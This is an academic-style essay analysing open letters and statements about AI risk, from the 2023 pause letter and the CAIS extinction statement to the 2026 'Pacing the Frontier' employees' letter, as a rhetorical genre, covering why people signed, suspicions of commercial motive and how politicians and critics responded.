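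The 2025 statement does not fit Heskes's rule as he put it. Its signatories called for a prohibition, which is blunter than a six-month pause, yet it has at least twice as many names as the pause letter. The signatories were also more varied. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, along with evangelical leaders and actors. The totals are weak evidence, because AI was far more prominent by then and one of the two counts includes 5,000 names from another group's petition. The prohibition is also softer than it sounds, since it would end once its two conditions were met, and Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Still, no leader of an AI company had signed by the end of October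 2025. A demand seems to put off mainly the people who would lose something if it were met, and an actor or a retired admiral loses nothing if OpenAI cannot build superintelligence.

"Pacing the Frontier" is a useful check on this because everyone who signed it worked for a company that would have to slow down. Their request is mild. They want governments to have the tools to pace AI development but do not ask anyone to use them yet. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

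Mowshowitz argues that the organisers wrote about as strong a text as they could without losing signatories. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through it clause by clause and found it too soft. The signatories say that society "may need the option to buy time", but Soares would have written of an option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. His view is a guess, since nobody circulated a blunter draft to see who would sign.

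Even so, the letter is more specific than the CAIS statement, with a named addressee and a definite thing to build. Insiders could accept it because the burden would come later and fall on their competitors too. Most of their colleagues did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 4 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening, ranging from nearly 10 per cent at Anthropic to 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. Some of the rest may have disagreed, and others may have feared for their jobs or not heard of the letter.

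### Why people signed the pause letter

In spring 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at MIT, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it. They wrote to the first hundred with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

Almost none of the signatories interviewed had signed in the hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory had not read the whole text. When asked why they signed anyway, they described whom they wanted to reach. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan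 Winfield wanted regulators to act, and others wanted the public to pay attention.

The sample is small and leans towards MIT and towards people willing to talk. The timing is a bigger problem, because most of the interviews took place a month or more after publication, when the letter was famous and no laboratory had paused. Someone who had hoped for a pause in March could easily recall in late April that they had never expected one. The interviewees' doubts about the letter's reasoning are more trustworthy, because they were mildly embarrassing to admit.

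Miller's second test asks for a need that people recognise together, not a bundle of private purposes. The letter's signatories rejected its request, but Struckman and Kupiec also found two points on which they agreed. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, and none thought it could be left entirely to the free market. That is a shared need, though a much less definite one than a six-month pause.

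Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line" of it and said that doomsday was not upon us. He was worried about political polarisation, better phishing emails and working people losing their jobs to automation. The first two of the letter's four questions are about propaganda and jobs, and the institute insists that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the market. For Miller, a genre turns a private intention into a purpose that others can recognise. By signing, Vardi turned his worries about phishing and lay-offs into a demand, shared with thousands of others, for public control of AI. However, he gave this account after reading the letter, so its wording may have shaped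 how he described his concerns.

The signatories of 2026 were just as divided. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signature list from the day of release, includes 70 public comments. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

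Some of them also explained what a joint letter could do that separate statements could not. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Knowledge is common when everyone has it and knows that the others have it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in rival laboratories and countries can see that the others want to slow down too. The prefaces to the CAIS statement and the 2025 statement use the same phrase about common knowledge. Miller's idea of exigence is similar, but she treats the shared recognition as something a writer can draw on. The organisers thought that many people already felt the need privately, and they published the names so that each could see that the others felt it too.

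### Who writes the letter

The institute wrote the letter Vardi signed and personally approached hundreds of researchers for their names weeks before publication. Academics who warn about climate change, by contrast, have often written their own letters. Graminius (2020), in *Conflating scholarly and science communication practices*, examined nine from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 13 of the people who started or co-wrote them. Three practices from academic publishing were central to how the letters worked: peer review, building a professional community and, to a lesser degree, earning professional merit. Graminius (2023), in *Research communication in the climate crisis*, argued that open letters also give researchers a space to think about their role as academics in the crisis. On that view, drafting a letter matters to its writers apart from any effect on readers.

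Graminius spoke mainly to people who wrote letters, and Struckman and Kupiec to people who signed one, so their findings are hard to compare. Still, they suggest why so many signatories of the pause letter disagreed with its text. Colleagues who draft a letter together can argue over a sentence until they accept it, but someone who receives a finished letter can only sign it or decline. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he considered the letter as a whole and decided that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

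### The charge of commercial motive

Company heads can gain more from a warning than professors can. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Requiring a licence for powerful models might cost a large company little and keep small ones out. Two weeks before the CAIS statement appeared, Altman had asked US senators to create an agency that would license such models.

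The pause letter raises the opposite suspicion, that companies trailing OpenAI wanted time to catch up. Fortune (2023) named Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, and Elon Musk among the letter's signatories. Musk had incorporated a rival company, xAI, the same month the letter appeared. A pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while most of its competitors could continue.

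Neither version explains most of the signatures, which came from academics and others with no AI company to protect. The CAIS statement also does not ask for licences. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That is good evidence that he believed it, though he may have had other reasons for signing in 2023.

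For Miller, an executive who hopes to hamper a rival can still give a warning, because a mixed motive does not change what kind of text someone has written. The motive does matter to readers deciding how far to trust the warning.

A sincere executive and a calculating one would sign the same sentence, so a signature doesn't show whether the signer is sincere. How executives act when the warning conflicts with their business interests is more informative, especially whether they support rules that would restrict their own company most and whether they say the same to officials in private. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to class its general-purpose systems as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, a label that brings strict legal duties. This counts against the company, but not decisively, because people can fear extinction and still think a particular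 rule is badly drafted.

Employees are a somewhat better test of motive than executives. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, so they could not have been seeking personal credit, although many AI employees own shares in their companies. Their employers also had a new reason to want international rules. By then, Fortune reports, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and US officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. A company restricted in this way might want rules for everyone because it fears what it is building, or because it wants its competitors to face the same restrictions. If the second motive is the main one, the company's support should fade once officials stop singling it out.

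## What the AI letters do and how readers responded

In 1992 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, issued the "World Scientists' Warning to Humanity" about environmental damage. In 2017 more than 15,000 scientists signed a "second notice", complaining that people had made too little progress on almost everything except the ozone layer. *How to Turn Accumulated Knowledge into Action* (Reiff and Bawarshi, 2020) treats this as a case of knowledge that did not lead to action. Yet the second notice makes sense only if the first text was a warning even though few people heeded it.

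Miller's third test, whether readers can take the texts as performing one coherent action, depends on the same distinction. She took the distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who founded speech-act theory. Austin separated what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning or promising, from what the speaker causes by saying it, such as alarm. Miller puts genre in the first category, writing that "the social action of genre is not the consequences of the speech act".

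No leading AI laboratory stopped training for six months after the pause letter, and critics can fairly count that against it as a campaign. But the letter could still have performed a coherent action, just as a petition is still a petition when a government rejects it. It would have failed in Miller's sense if readers had been unable to tell what the signatories were doing.

### Four candidate actions

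Both 2023 texts can most obviously be read as warnings, in which people who know the field tell others about a danger so that they will take care. A warning does not require certainty that the harm will happen, and those who give it can disagree about the remedy, as many signatories did. But novelists and lone professors warn about AI too, so warning alone does not explain why the organisers collected names.

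If the letters are petitions, that would explain why they carry signatories' names. Reiff and Bawarshi list four moves in a petition: an address to an authority, a grievance, a recommended action and a list of signatories. The pause letter has all four, although it is addressed first to companies rather than a government. The CAIS statement has signatures and a very general recommendation, but no addressee or grievance.

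The organisers of the CAIS statement said they wanted to create common knowledge of experts' concern. Putting a shared belief on record is an action in Miller's sense, because it is complete once people can see the names together. The CAIS statement fits this kind of action better than the pause letter does, because its signatories had only one sentence to agree on. Readers of the pause letter saw thousands of names under its claims and could not tell which signatories rejected them.

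The organisers may also have been recruiting supporters. Reiff and Bawarshi draw on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that the most important readers of a petition may be the people who sign it, because the list tells organisers who sympathises with them. An American woman who signed an anti-slavery petition in the nineteenth century might go on to join a society, attend a fair or give money. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, later mailed out petitions with a donation card. But recruitment is an effect, because organisers who invite people to join have recruited them only if they accept.

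Warning is therefore the only action that both texts clearly perform. The signatures make it a joint warning, and the pause letter is also a petition.

### How readers settle what a text was

Writers do not decide a text's genre alone. Freadman compares communication to tennis, in that people exchange shots rather than finished meanings. A player can serve with a particular return in mind, but the opponent reads the speed, direction and spin of the ball and decides what to play. Similarly, she argues, a text's genre is provisional, and the response can change which genre it turns out to have been. The analogy is limited because readers of an open letter, unlike tennis players, may not know which game they are playing.

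Reiff and Bawarshi add that readers select their responses, which the text alone does not cause. For example, if someone remarks that it is hot in here and a listener opens a window, the listener had to take the remark as being about temperature rather than the mood of the meeting, be near a window, and feel entitled to open it.

In September 2023 two politicians quoted the CAIS statement in full but used it differently. In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts had "warned us recently", and read out the statement. By saying "us", she supplied the addressee that the statement lacks. She then asked for quick adoption of the EU's AI Act and proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the body that assesses climate science for governments.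 She also announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's supercomputers, which would increase AI training.

She could have quoted the pause letter, but its demand would have been awkward to combine with an offer of computing power. The CAIS signatories had asked for nothing specific, so she could add her own proposals.

Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted the same sentence to the UN General Assembly and called it an "expert consensus". In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) object that he left out the many scholars who disagree. They are right that the signatures can't establish a consensus, because the list contains only people who agreed.

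Academics have also read details into the statement that are not there. In *AI going rogue?*, a critical review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that the statement "urged global leaders" to act, though it mentions no leaders. One reader took the statement as a warning to Europe, another as a finding and others as an appeal to governments, but all of them understood that people in the field were raising an alarm about extinction.

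### What followed the letters and what they caused

By the time von der Leyen spoke, seven large technology companies in the United States had agreed to voluntary rules on safety, security and trust. These rules are closer to the safety work that the pause letter's signatories wanted done during the pause than to a pause itself. The letter may have contributed, but the companies also faced a coming European law and a public that had just discovered ChatGPT, and it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much each of these mattered.

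There is some reason to expect the letters to have little direct effect. Reiff and Bawarshi cite a report in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that academics' petitions seem to do better when they concern universities. A campaign to rename a Yale college got further than one to stop the Senate confirming Jeff Sessions as attorney general. Most signatories of the pause letter came from outside the laboratories it addressed.

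The effect of the CAIS statement on European law is easy to overstate. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement, so von der Leyen was using the statement to hurry along a law she already wanted. Bareis and colleagues cite her speech as a sign that the idea of catastrophic AI is "materializing in policy decisions", but her quoting the statement shows only that she found it useful. They have a better example in SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. The Center for AI Safety influenced the legislature by helping to draft the bill, which the governor vetoed. The center's statement may also have made legislators more willing to listen, but that would be hard to measure.

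The letters' influence is easier to trace in 2026. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier". In September he published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. The repeated phrase is good evidence that he was taking up the employees' letter, though not that it changed his mind. Altman's support is more striking because he had objected to the pause letter in 2023, but three years of progress in AI could explain it equally well.

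David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin 2026) reports that he wanted the companies held in check by product liability rather than a system of government approval. He also said "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

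Sacks treated the warning as an opening bid in a negotiation. In Bitzer's terms, he denied that the need was rhetorical. He has a point, since a company that slowed down first would be easier to believe, even if its competitors carried on. His own remedy is weaker, because courts award damages after the harm and no company could pay damages greater than its assets.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepted more of Amodei's warning and used it to criticize him. He agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wanted readers to take Amodei "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

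### Whether warnings create the threat

Westerstrand and colleagues argue that such texts do more than describe a danger, because talk about a new technology shapes how people develop, regulate and fund it. Whoever dominates that talk therefore gains indirect power over what others do. They then assess the claim that AI could surpass human intelligence and cause human extinction, using three standards from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas: a claim should be true, sincerely meant, and legitimate under the norms that apply.

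In their view the claim does badly on all three:

- **Truth.** It assumes that intelligence can be explained by the workings of matter, which they consider a philosophical confusion.
- **Sincerity.** Many of the people who make it stand to profit from AI, although the paper concedes that some believe it and that outsiders cannot inspect motives.
- **Legitimacy.** It relies on Western ideas of individual freedom and neglects people whom AI already harms.

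As a result, they argue, governments give attention and money to a machine that does not exist. They point to Britain, which in 2023 closed an independent board on AI ethics while building up a task force whose recruits had worked at AI companies and at organisations such as the Center for AI Safety.

The phrase "talking existential risk into being" can mean that talk turned extinction from AI into a public problem, which is true and close to Miller's own view that people make an exigence together. It can also mean that the danger is nothing but talk, which does not follow from the first meaning. Scientists had to persuade the public that the thinning of the ozone layer mattered, but the layer was thinning regardless of what they said.

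Miller's theory cannot settle whether the danger is real. To show that it isn't, Westerstrand and colleagues need an argument about machines, and theirs is mostly about consciousness and understanding, which a system could lack and still do great harm. Their doubts about what AI can do have also become less plausible. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei reports that AI models, which could hardly program at all four years earlier, now write most of the leading AI companies' software. This progress weakens any argument that AI must stay below human ability, though it doesn't make extinction likely.

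A warning could still add to the danger if it persuaded governments that AI brings great power and that they must build it first. Westerstrand and colleagues cite Britain's plan to become "a global AI superpower", but that plan dates from 2021, before either letter. A better example is von der Leyen, who offered supercomputers a few minutes after she quoted the sentence about extinction, though she may well have planned the offer anyway.

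Others object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* lists this as one of three common objections and names Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg among the critics of the extinction narrative. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* treats the pause letter as part of a struggle over the agenda and says the real dangers are surveillance and data theft. The British case supports the objection, but the European one counts against it, because von der Leyen used a sentence about extinction to promote a law that deals largely with present uses of AI, such as hiring.

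### Signs that readers recognise the type

In her reply to Freadman, Miller wrote that what becomes stable in a genre is people's shared recognition of it, which shows in "naming, replication, and metacommentary". That is, people name the genre, produce more examples of it and discuss how it works.

The names given to these texts are weak evidence that they form a single genre. "Open letter" is far too broad a term, and the organisers of the CAIS text and the 2025 text on superintelligence called them statements. Bareis and colleagues call the pause letter an "appeal for a moratorium". The web page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* groups the texts together, but a list organised by topic can contain several genres.

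Replication is easier to find. The 2025 statement follows the CAIS pattern of a very short text with a preface about common knowledge. Opponents have published letters too. On 30 October 2023, just before Britain's summit on AI safety, 122 non-governmental organisations signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They copied the medium but used it for a different action, to protest at the dominance of industry voices.

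Reiff and Bawarshi describe a climate petition against limits on greenhouse gases. Its sponsors have collected signatures since 1998, by their own count from 31,487 American scientists. They sent it out with a paper that imitated the typeface and layout of the National Academy of Sciences' journal, and the Academy called the project a deliberate attempt to mislead. Such imitation works only if readers already know what a joint declaration by scientists looks like and why it carries weight.

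Open letters also attract plenty of commentary. Reiff and Bawarshi use the term "meta-genre" for texts that guide people in producing other texts. The campaign site MoveOn, for instance, advises people to deliver online petitions in person to be sure the target has seen them. Tom Heskes's advice to scientists about cautious and blunt wording gives similar guidance for open letters, but it covers letters on any subject. Nate Soares's clause-by-clause criticism of "Pacing the Frontier" is better evidence, because he was judging how well the letter worked as a warning about AI.

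### Executives' essays

By 2026 commentators also had settled expectations of a related type of text, the long essay by the head of an AI company. Parekh, a newsletter writer, wrote in *AI: Anthropic founder/CEO Dario Amodei's latest AI Essay* that founders of leading AI companies like to write essays on where AI is heading, which typically mix hope and fear. Weinberg, in *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, noted that Amodei habitually puts his most important messages in essays on his own website. Karpf regularly dissects what he calls "manifestos and missives from tech CEOs". Ojha wrote in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* that whenever Amodei writes this way "a familiar critique follows", that he is stoking fear to protect his market position. Ojha rejected the critique, but it could be familiar only because readers had met this kind of text before.

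These essays arguably belong to the same genre as the letters. Their writers respond to the same need for care before anyone can prove how bad the danger is, and critics raise the same suspicion about their motives. Altman and Musk also endorsed the September essay, which is similar to signing a letter.

But an essayist does not have to find words that thousands of other people will accept. Amodei's January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", ran to 20,000 words, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens with two hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a large group of signatories would probably not have agreed to. More importantly, an essay gives one powerful person's view, whereas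 a joint letter shows that many people are worried and willing to say so together. The essays are better classed as a separate genre, in which the writer sets out a programme and the warning is what Miller calls a gesture towards another genre. The September essay comes closest to the letters, because heads of rival companies backed it in public.

### Science, petitioning and company business

Miller concluded that the Environmental Impact Statement was not a genre because it had to meet conflicting requirements from science, law and administration. The AI letters have a similar problem. Scientists should say how uncertain they are, petitioners need a short text with a firm demand, and company heads avoid commitments that would lose them business.

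No AI letter has met all three requirements. The pause letter makes a firm demand, but in doing so it lost the scientists' caution and the executives' signatures. Executives signed the CAIS statement because it called for almost nothing, and the employees' letter of 2026 because it left the actual slowing down for later. Readers have also interpreted the texts differently, with Dowden finding a consensus and UMBAU a struggle over the agenda. On this evidence, the letters look much like the impact statements.

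The comparison with impact statements fails because readers disagreed about different things. Readers of impact statements could not agree on what the documents were for, while most disputes about the AI letters are about whether to believe the warning and trust the people giving it. Someone who calls a letter hype or a panic still understands that its signatories are warning of a danger. A warning can also leave room for scientific doubt, as the 1955 manifesto did, whereas the required form of an impact statement could not.

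The second argument is stronger for the letters' warnings, and the first is stronger for their requests. Von der Leyen and Dowden readily repeated the CAIS warning to a parliament and to the United Nations, while Ricardo Baeza-Yates signed the pause letter even though he thought its request was wrong.
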